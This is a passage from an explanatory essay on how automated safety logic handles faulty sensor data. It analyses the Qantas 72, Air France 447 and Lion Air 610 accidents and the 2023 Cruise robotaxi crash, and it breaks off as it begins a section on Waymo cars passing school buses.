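On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, on its way from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:42 local time the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon without a command from the pilots. The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker drop followed less than three minutes later. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), at least 110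 passengers and nine crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, 50 minutes after the first drop.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the airflow becomes turbulent and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. Lowering the nose corrects this. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3 degrees.

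In an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the computers calculate that the angle of attack is too high, they lower the nose and the pilot cannot override them, so the angle measurement must be accurate.

The aircraft had three sensor units, each connected to its own small vane on the outside of the fuselage. Vane 1 was on the left, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. The flight control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and applied these rules:

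- Normally, they averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.
- If angle 1 or angle 2 differed too much from the middle value of the three, they froze the last good result and used it for 1.2 seconds.
- If any angle stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, they excluded that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. If they had excluded unit 1 or 2, they then averaged the remaining two angles.
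- If they had excluded no unit by the end of the freeze, they averaged the current angles from units 1 and 2. For this one sample, they did not limit the change or check the angles against the middle value.

The freeze is a form of suppression, and the exclusion is a latch that holds until the flight ends. Together they dealt with most faults. If an angle jumped and stayed wrong, the computers excluded the unit before the freeze ended. If an angle drifted, they excluded the unit once the angle had drifted far enough. A single short spike had no effect, and neither did further spikes that began and ended during the freeze.

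### The second spike

About two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 began sending short bursts of false data. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) explains that the unit had probably labelled altitude data as angle of attack. It did not mark these readings as invalid. Investigators never found out what triggered the fault.

Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulator with two spikes from unit 1. The table follows the angle that the computers used.

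| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (frozen) |
| Up to 1.2 seconds | Back to normal, then a second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (frozen) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually to 2.3° |

When the freeze ended, the computers calculated (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26 degrees. The limit on the rate of change, a safeguard against false readings, did not apply to that first sample, so the calculated angle jumped at once. The limit applied to later samples and slowed the angle's return to normal after the spike.

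Two automatic protections responded by moving the elevators at the tail to push the nose down. One, which guards against stalls, moved them 4 degrees. The other, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angles of attack, added 6 degrees, for a total of 10 of the 15 degrees available. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

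A larger spike would have done less harm. If it had reached about 58 degrees instead of 50.6, the average would have exceeded 30 degrees and the computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection, which accounted for 4 of the 10 degrees of nose-down elevator command.

The aircraft's fault detection then disabled functions on two working computers. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other's calculations. The channels had read the false angle at slightly different moments, so their results disagreed. As a result, the first computer stopped controlling the elevators and another shut down. Following the instructions on their display, the crew restarted the computer that had shut down. The faulty sensor unit stayed in use, and 37 seconds after the restart the nose dropped again.

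Airbus could reproduce the second drop only with at least four spikes in a row and two freezes. This time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. More of the computers' internal checks failed, and the system switched to the mode without stall protection. That left only the 6-degree protection, which explains why the second drop was weaker.

### What the computers did not remember

A unit that was wrong a second ago is more likely to be wrong now than one that has worked all day. Once a freeze ended, the computers kept no record that the unit had been wrong. Airbus had chosen 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old angle while manoeuvring. It did not base the period on how long a faulty unit might take to recover.

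The one-second rule did accumulate evidence, but only while a deviation continued without a break. At 25 comparisons a second, it required about 25 bad readings in a row. Like the defibrillator that needed 32 fast heartbeats in a row, it could miss a fault that came and went. Unit 1 kept sending spikes until the aircraft landed, but each lasted less than a second, so the computers never excluded it. The flight recorder captured 42 spikes, though it sampled only one in 16 of the angles the unit sent.

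A calculation with invented rates shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose a healthy unit sends a spike once in ten hours, or in one ten-second interval out of 3,600, while a faulty unit sends one in a quarter of such intervals. An interval with a spike then multiplies the odds of a fault by 900, and a quiet interval multiplies them by about 0.75. If the odds start at one in a million, three intervals with spikes and eight without, 110 seconds in total, raise the probability of a fault to almost 99%. On Flight 72, 113 seconds passed between the first recorded spike and the first drop.

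Unit 1 also showed other signs of a fault. Each unit used the same processor for air data and for data on the aircraft's motion and orientation. Within five seconds of the first errors, unit 1 had marked some of its motion data as invalid, and the crew soon saw a fault message. But the computers checked the two kinds of data separately, so the invalid motion data did not affect how they used unit 1's angle of attack.

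Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, in *Online Diagnosis and Recovery* (2007), describe a better way to track faults over time. Their system keeps a penalty counter for each component. Every error raises the counter, severe errors raise it more, and the system isolates the component when the counter reaches a threshold. A long enough run of correct behaviour clears the component's record. They cite earlier work showing that treating every fault as permanent makes a system less reliable than it could be, as does treating every fault as temporary. The first policy uses up healthy spares, and the second leaves failing parts in service.

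On the A330, such a rule might add one point for each spike, subtract one for every ten quiet minutes, and exclude the unit at three points. The recorder captured 29 spikes of 50.6 degrees in about 12 minutes, or one every 25 seconds on average. At that rate, the unit would reach three points about 50 seconds after the first spike, roughly a minute before the first drop. A healthy unit with one spike in ten hours would never exceed one point.

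A penalty counter can also exclude a component too quickly. Serafini and colleagues warn that a system that checks very often will count one temporary fault many times and may isolate a healthy component. The same problem occurs when correlated video frames are counted as separate votes. On the A330, a counter that added a point at each of the 25 comparisons per second would exclude a unit after a single spike of 0.12 seconds, so the rule has to count each spike once, however many bad readings it contains.

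Evidence about the unit had also been lost between flights. It had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew received false warnings for half an hour, until they switched off the unit's air data. The failure did not affect the aircraft's path. Maintenance staff realigned and tested the unit, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. The ATSB found that the industry tracked such faults poorly unless someone removed the unit for examination.

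### A two-second check near the ground

Above 500 feet, the stall protection acted at once, but below that height it acted only if the angle the computers used had stayed above the limit for at least two seconds. Requiring more evidence near the ground makes sense, because a false nose-down command is most dangerous when there is little height for recovery. The 6-degree protection worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps retracted, so it could not act during a normal approach.

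According to the ATSB, spikes like those on Flight 72 could not have triggered the stall protection below 500 feet, because any spike longer than one second would have made the computers exclude the unit. In simulations just above 500 feet, where there was no delay, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

A two-second check at every altitude would have helped Flight 72 only a little. In the first drop, the false angle stayed above the limit for about 1.8 seconds, so the check would have narrowly blocked the stall protection's 4 degrees but left the other 6. The margin was narrow because the check applied to the filtered angle, and the filter had stretched a 0.4-second false reading to about 1.8 seconds. A confirmation time protects better if it applies to the raw readings and requires them from more than one sensor.

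### Why Airbus chose this algorithm

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values. On Flight 72, that would have been an angle close to 2.3 degrees, even during the spikes. But when an aircraft flies slightly sideways, both vanes on the right can give similar wrong angles. The middle value is then wrong, and the left vane may be the only accurate one.

Airbus encountered this problem in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares most of its systems with the A330. The algorithm at that time came from the smaller A320 and had no freeze. The two vanes on the right were temporarily wrong, and the computers excluded the correct unit on the left. In response, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the freeze. It would not let the computers rely on an old angle for more than 1.2 seconds, so it also prevented a second freeze from starting before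 they had taken in a new angle.

The computers needed a fresh reading to meet that requirement, but they accepted it unchecked when they could have compared the three angles again before using unit 1. The ATSB lists other measures that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect: limiting how fast each incoming angle could change, rejecting angles outside a plausible range, or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It adds that every extra check takes up processing capacity and can introduce new errors. The freeze is an example, as it was itself a remedy for an earlier fault.

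### Was the design reasonable?

The ATSB judged many of Airbus's methods to be state of the art for the early 1990s. The safety assessment ran to more than 2,000 pages and included the possibility that a false angle of attack could push the nose down against the crew's inputs. But it identified only one way this could happen: two units giving wrong angles at the same time. It put the probability of that below one in a billion per flight hour.

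Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had never seen more than a few on one flight. The manufacturer of the sensor units had not foreseen the fault either. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which false data from one unit had pushed the nose down. European rules classed such an event as "hazardous", meaning it could seriously injure some of those on board but was unlikely to destroy the aircraft. The rules allowed such events at most once in ten million flight hours, so one in over 28 million was within the limit.

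A single event is weak evidence of the true rate, though, because it is statistically compatible with anything from about one event in five million hours to one in a billion. Airbus had set itself a stricter target than the rules did, of less than one event in a billion hours. If the design had only just met that target, the chance of seeing at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%.

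The low estimate of risk depended on spikes being rare and unrelated. If a unit sends two 0.4-second spikes at random moments in a ten-hour flight, the chance that the second is present 1.2 seconds after the first began is about 1 in 45,000. But if it sends such spikes every 25 seconds on average, the chance is 1.6% (0.4/25) after each spike, and a false angle gets through about every 26 minutes. Unit 1 caused two drops in less than five minutes, so its spikes probably came in clusters.

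Airbus could also have found the flaw without knowing that this fault existed. The ATSB concluded that systematically testing every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially in the transitions between them, would probably have revealed it. Such a search is impractical for a whole flight control system, but more feasible for a small change to a critical part. For example, testing two spikes with 125 different gaps between them and 25 different lengths takes 3,125 simulated runs, and Airbus already had a simulator that let engineers insert false sensor readings. However, the ATSB doubts that anyone would have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem, and it could not establish how thoroughly Airbus had searched nearly 20 years earlier.

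The defence is therefore convincing for the sensor fault, which nobody had seen before, but weaker for the algorithm. Airbus had concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single unit, but for one sample after each freeze, this was true only if the unit had recovered.

### The redesign

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews that if a unit reported a fault in its motion data, they should switch off its air data as well. Crews would then be treating a fault in one half of the unit as evidence that the other half might be faulty too. In December 2008 a sensor unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The crew switched off its air data 28 seconds after the fault began, and the nose did not drop.

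Airbus then changed the software. The computers still average the angles from units 1 and 2, but they no longer freeze the result for 1.2 seconds. They monitor each angle for repeated swings and, if they find a problem, exclude that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Separate short spikes can now lead to exclusion. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and European regulators approved the final software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models during 2011. Flight Safety Australia reports that Qantas has also switched to sensor units from another manufacturer.

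The drawback of permanent exclusion is that a unit excluded by mistake cannot return during the flight. With only two units left, the computers can detect a disagreement but have no third reading to show which one is wrong. False angle-of-attack readings also contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

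## Air France 447 and Lion Air 610: a warning that cut out and a command that restarted

On Flight 72, the computers accepted false angles of attack. On Air France Flight 447, also an Airbus A330, they rejected readings that correctly showed a very high angle, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, a computer pushed the nose down because of a false angle reading, and pushed it down again each time the pilots corrected.

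### How a low airspeed silenced the stall warning

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its *Pitot probes*, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The table is based on the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

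| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 2:10:51 | The warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns from a rest break |
| About 2:11:45 | The warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose; soon afterwards the warning returns |
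| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

When the measured speeds fell, the flight controls switched to a mode without the stall protection that had lowered the nose on Flight 72. The stall warning still worked. The copilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell, killing everyone aboard.

The warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold. But if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat all three angles as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This cut-off is meant to prevent false warnings, because the vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to work properly.

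By the time the warning stopped, the probes were clear of ice, but air was hitting them from so far below that they measured much too low a speed. The aircraft was moving far faster than 60 knots. At the end of the recording, its ground speed was 107 knots and it was descending at almost 11,000 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, these combine to give a speed of about 150 knots through the air.

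When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angles became valid again and the warning returned. The warning could stop when he made the mistake of raising the nose. It restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the pilot appears to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning again.

The two short warnings at the start had also ended too soon, for a different reason. The second should have lasted about two seconds longer. The warning's threshold depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. BEA concluded that ice in all three probes had probably made the measured Mach numbers too low. The threshold then jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack, so the warning stopped before the angle had fallen below the correct threshold.

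### What the BEA concluded about the crew

The 60-knot cut-off did not cause the stall. The pilots had already heard the warning for 54 seconds without mentioning it or lowering the nose enough. The captain entered the cockpit about three seconds before the warning first went silent. BEA judged that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he was trying to understand the situation, but it also found that the repeated starts and stops had certainly added to his confusion. It is unknown whether the pilot flying took the silence as a sign that pulling up was working.

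The short early warnings may have done more harm by making the later one seem false. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The stall warning sounded in nine, generally because of turbulence, and crews often doubted it.

The report gives several other reasons for the accident:

- The copilots had no high-altitude training in flying manually or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and they never started that procedure.
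- No message told them that the computers had found a disagreement between the speeds.
- The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, partly because he misread the shaking caused by the stall.
- Surprise and confusion broke down the cooperation between the two copilots.

Airbus and Air France already knew about ice in the probes and had begun replacing them. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

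### Guidance that came back by itself

The pilots' displays also included a *flight director*, a pair of bars that show how to move the nose to follow a chosen path. The bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable and reappeared several times without anyone pressing a button. By contrast, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control were latched off, and the release condition was a pilot's decision to switch them back on.

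Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. At 2:10:26 they came back with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was then climbing. They disappeared again, returned with a target of 1,400 feet per minute, and were still indicating a climb when the stall warning started at 2:10:51. BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the pilot but could not be sure he had followed them. It recommended that European regulators review whether the bars should return without crew action, and that the bars either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning.

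The bars can return when two speeds agree, but agreement is weak evidence that the speeds are right if ice has blocked both probes. In two of the 13 earlier cases, an autopilot was back in use while two speeds matched but were both wrong. In December 2010, European regulators told crews in this situation not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. Unlike the 1.2-second freeze on Flight 72, this wait ends only after a period of plausible readings. Crews must still judge whether a speed is plausible, because two blocked probes can agree for more than 30 seconds.

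### A latch written into law

Aviation rules require a stall warning to persist. Under section 25.207(c) of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft, a stall warning that has begun "must continue until the angle of attack is reduced" to about the angle at which it started. This wording is in the section as amended by the FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25*, which was published on 26 November 2002 and took effect a month later. European authorities had adopted equivalent stall requirements on 1 October 2000, and EASA's current *CS 25.201 Stall demonstration* contains the same sentence. The US sentence was unchanged in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations.

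The rule describes a latch, which keeps the warning on until the angle of attack falls. A plain threshold gives the same result as long as the computers have valid angles and the threshold doesn't move. If the data disappear, a plain threshold stops the warning because the computers have nothing to compare, but a latch keeps it on because the computers haven't detected a fall in the angle.

On Flight 447, the continuous warning began at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and no valid reading after the cut-off was below 35 degrees, so a latched warning would have sounded from 2:10:51 until the impact 3 minutes and 37 seconds later. Lowering the nose would not have set it off, because it would already have been sounding, and raising the nose could not have stopped it.

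This does not prove that the A330 broke the rule. Regulators first certified it in 1993, and a new type normally has to meet the standards in force when its manufacturer applies for certification, so the 2000 and 2002 amendments would not automatically have applied. A warning with the cut-off could also pass flight tests. In the test procedure in EASA's current rules, the pilot slows the aircraft gradually and recovers as soon as it stalls, which is unlikely to produce an angle of attack of 40 degrees or a measured speed below 60 knots.

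Missing data should make a system less certain only as fast as the situation is likely to change. Suppose the probability of a stall is 99% when the data disappear, and a stalled aircraft has a 1% chance of recovering in each second. After ten seconds without data, the probability of a stall is still about 90%. The warning stopped as if that probability had dropped to zero in the first second. A speed below 60 knots is also alarming in itself, because an A330 cannot fly normally at that speed.

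If a vane sticks at a high angle and its data then disappear, a latched stall warning will keep sounding falsely until something else releases it. The computers could make a rough check from the aircraft's motion. At the end of Air France 447's recording, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft was descending at about 45 degrees. Ignoring wind, that puts the angle of attack at about 60 degrees. This estimate doesn't need the vanes or an accurate airspeed.

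The computers could also keep the 60-knot limit for starting a warning and drop it for ending one. A parked or taxiing aircraft would still give no false warnings, but a warning that began in flight would continue. BEA asked European regulators to review how the warning works at very low measured speeds, and noted that a permanent warning might also help if ice or other particles disrupted the speed readings.

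### How MCAS restarted after each correction

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed its handling at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing gave the flight control computer a function called *MCAS*, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose.

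The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, which led to this cycle:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
2. A pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control column, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
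4. Five seconds later, the sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS activated again with its full 2.5 degrees available.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain repeatedly moved the stabiliser back and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser moved further and further nose-down, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing everyone aboard.

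The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree activation, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees further towards nose-down after eight cycles. With short corrections, the aircraft could therefore get further out of trim over time, even though each correction moved the stabiliser in the right direction.

On Flight 610, the angle reading had stayed high throughout, so when the computer reset after each of the pilot's corrections, it renewed a false command in response to the same evidence. Resetting would have been reasonable if a high angle after a correction were a new event. The opposite happened on Flight 447, where the system dropped a true alarm when its data became doubtful.

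### What the crew and the maintenance staff knew

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew, with help from another pilot travelling in the cockpit, used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor, then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported problems with airspeed and altitude, but not the continuous stall warning or their use of the cut-off switches. The next crew therefore didn't learn what had happened or which remedy had worked.

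The sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Maintenance staff fitted it the day before the accident without catching the error. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), examines this replacement, the airline's handling of repeated faults, and the crew's training, workload and cooperation. It also examines the assumptions behind MCAS's certification about how quickly pilots would recognise and respond to a fault.

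The crew of Flight 610 faced a continuous false stall warning, and the two pilots' displays disagreed on speed and altitude. Their manuals did not explain MCAS. The existing procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, one that moves without a command, included using the cut-off switches. But it described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped each time a pilot used the trim switch. The crew did not connect the symptoms with the procedure and never used the switches.

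In November 2018, an emergency directive from US regulators told 737 MAX crews to use that procedure if a false angle reading made the stabiliser move repeatedly. The directive did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people. That crew used the cut-off switches, but they could not move the stabiliser enough by hand because the aircraft was flying fast and the stabiliser was far out of position. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The cut-off switches worked as a latch that the pilots controlled, but they left the stabiliser wherever MCAS had put it. A safer design would have stopped MCAS before it moved the stabiliser so far.

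### Limits on repeated automatic action

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. In November 2020, a US airworthiness directive required new flight control software before the aircraft could return to service.

| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
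| Could activate again five seconds after each correction | Activates once, then only after the angle has fallen and risen again |
| Could move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to counter with the control column | Always leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |

When Boeing announced the redesign in 2019, it gave the limit for disagreement as 5.5 degrees, far below the 21-degree error on Flight 610.

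The second change is a latch much like the one in the stall warning rule. A stall warning must continue until the angle of attack falls far enough, and MCAS must not activate a second time until it does. On Flight 610, where the sensor stayed 21 degrees too high, this limit alone would have allowed only one activation.

Limiting MCAS to one activation per high-angle event would not be enough if the reading kept jumping up and returning to normal, like the spikes on Flight 72. Each spike could then count as a new event and trigger another activation. Comparing the sensors guards against that, but it means MCAS shuts off when they disagree. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without MCAS. A designer could not let a stall warning shut off in the same way without providing another way to detect a stall.

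### What a human correction tells the system

The original MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switch, but it did not count the correction as evidence that the sensor might be wrong. Invented figures can illustrate how strong that evidence could be. Suppose that, before any correction, about one MCAS activation in a hundred comes from a false reading, and that pilots trim against 90% of false activations and 10% of justified ones. Each correction then multiplies the odds of a false reading by 9.

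| Corrections | Probability that the reading is false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the computer would have had strong reason to stop after three or four activations. But the calculation treats each correction as independent. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation will probably make the next correction under the same misunderstanding, so later corrections should count for less.

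The pilot flying Air France 447 kept pulling the nose up although the stall warning was correct. If pilots under stress oppose half of all justified commands instead of 10%, each correction multiplies the odds that the reading is false by only 1.8, and four corrections raise the probability to 10%. A second sensor is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the pilot's understanding.

Repeated corrections should therefore affect actions and warnings differently. After two corrections, for example, MCAS could require confirmation from the second sensor before moving the stabiliser again. A stall warning should not stop just because the pilot is pulling up, since that may be the mistake the warning is meant to prevent. If the sensors disagree, the computer can stop acting on the suspect reading and alert the crew. Boeing had designed such an alert for every 737 MAX, but because of a software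 error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought.

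## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis: moving off after a stop

Uber's test car acted too late, but a driverless car can also do harm by leaving a stop while the reason for stopping still holds. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and moved off about a twentieth of a second later with her underneath. Two years later Waymo recalled its robotaxis because some had stopped for school buses and then driven past while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

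### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman walked across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published Exponent's report with some passages removed. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

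| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk; the car is accelerating towards it at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; the car has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | Cruise's software drops its track of her and from then on detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead; the car is travelling at 18.4 mph |
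| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| By 5 | Remote staff are receiving video and sound from the car |
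| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The woman survived with serious injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided hitting her, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. A rough calculation gives the same result: at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needed 4.2 metres to stop and had 6.6. With instant brakes, it could have started braking as late as about half a second before impact and still stopped in time. The software commanded braking a quarter of a second before impact, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

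A graded action, such as braking gently when the Nissan hit her, could have made the late reaction harmless. If the car had started slowing then at 2 metres per second squared, it would have been about 11 metres away and travelling at 8 mph by the time she entered its lane, and the same braking would have stopped it in just over 3 metres. The software would only have needed to treat a pedestrian collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down, without predicting where she would land.

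### A pedestrian lost from tracking

Unlike Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's past positions when it reclassified her, Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian entirely, although she had been in plain view for more than half a minute. It finally braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

That presumption was right, but the software did not use it when deciding what to do after the stop. It based its response on the object tracks from just before the impact. At that point the car's body was hiding much of the woman from its lidar, and the software concluded that something had hit the side of the car.

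The software last labelled her a pedestrian when she was less than 3 metres in front of the car. The car then travelled about 10 metres before it stopped, and the software had not tracked her leaving. She was therefore most likely under the car or right beside it.

The software could have kept the car still whenever it lost track of a pedestrian and then detected an impact within two seconds. That combination is very rare, so the rule wouldn't have affected ordinary driving. If a car had to stay still until it found everyone it had lost track of, it would hardly ever drive, because people walk behind vans and into shops all the time.

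The left side camera also provided direct evidence, showing the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them after the collision but didn't classify or track them. The car entered the mode that slowed it two seconds after the wheel spin, and took three more seconds to stop. Even then, the software had recognised only that the car wasn't moving properly.

### Two stops that both counted as safe

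A *minimal risk condition* is the state an automated car should end up in when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The engineering society SAE defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stop and stay where it was after others. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

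Whether a robotaxi should move after a collision depends on what happened. A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road, and another vehicle may hit it. If a passing car has scraped the robotaxi's side, the robotaxi should usually move out of the way. If someone may be lying in front of it or underneath, it should not move at all.

Moving a stopped car to the side of the road can be unsafe even if both positions are safe. Cruise's software began to pull over because it had recorded a side impact. Pulling over had almost no benefit, since the car was already in the outermost lane. The software didn't recognize this because of an error in its map.

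### What a short wait would have cost

Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, or about three seconds after it first stopped. They reported seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but by then the car "was already pulling over to the side". If it had stood still for those three seconds, they would have had a chance to keep it there.

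Waiting would not have delayed other traffic much, since the car ended up blocking the lane anyway. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car in place.

Most collisions don't leave anyone under the car, so a fair estimate of the delay has to count the waits after all of them. Cruise estimated that a collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars had some kind of collision every 100,000 miles and waited one minute after each, they would block a lane for a total of 100 to 1,000 minutes for every collision like this one.

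The one-shot rule gives the same answer for a single collision. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait unless the probability that someone is underneath is below about 0.01%. If one side-impact label in a hundred is wrong, and a person is under the car in one in ten of those cases, the probability is 0.1%. That is ten times the limit, so even a fairly reliable label would not justify moving off at once. Waiting is also easier to reverse than an injury, since the car can still pull over a minute later.

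Waiting helps only if the car stays still until someone clears it to move. If the car moved off whenever staff hadn't answered after five seconds, waiting would help only when they answered in time. Staff can also misjudge a situation, as when Cruise's staff in San Francisco initially rated the crash as minor because the remote team had described it that way.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision, and says no car should move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath the car.

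### The recall and Cruise's account

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide, and on 2 November it recalled the software in 950 cars under recall 23E-086. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and picks the response. It said that an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall report doesn't mention any wait for remote staff.

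Cruise called the recall "voluntary" and the crash a "singular incident", but it also estimated that such a collision could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that mileage, the same fault would produce a dangerous collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

In January 2024, Cruise said that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman, but Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided her. "Unavoidably" would be easier to defend if a human had been driving, because Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human could not have reacted that fast, though some drivers would have braked or swerved. Cruise's employees had called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash.

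The company also disputed that it had meant to mislead anyone. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a full video in its briefings with officials, but that poor connections probably disrupted it in three of them and nobody pointed out the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof of intent to deceive. Cruise accepted these conclusions, and its chief executive left.

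### Why Waymo's cars left school buses too soon

A US school bus that is loading or unloading flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to students getting off and then passed the extended stop arm.

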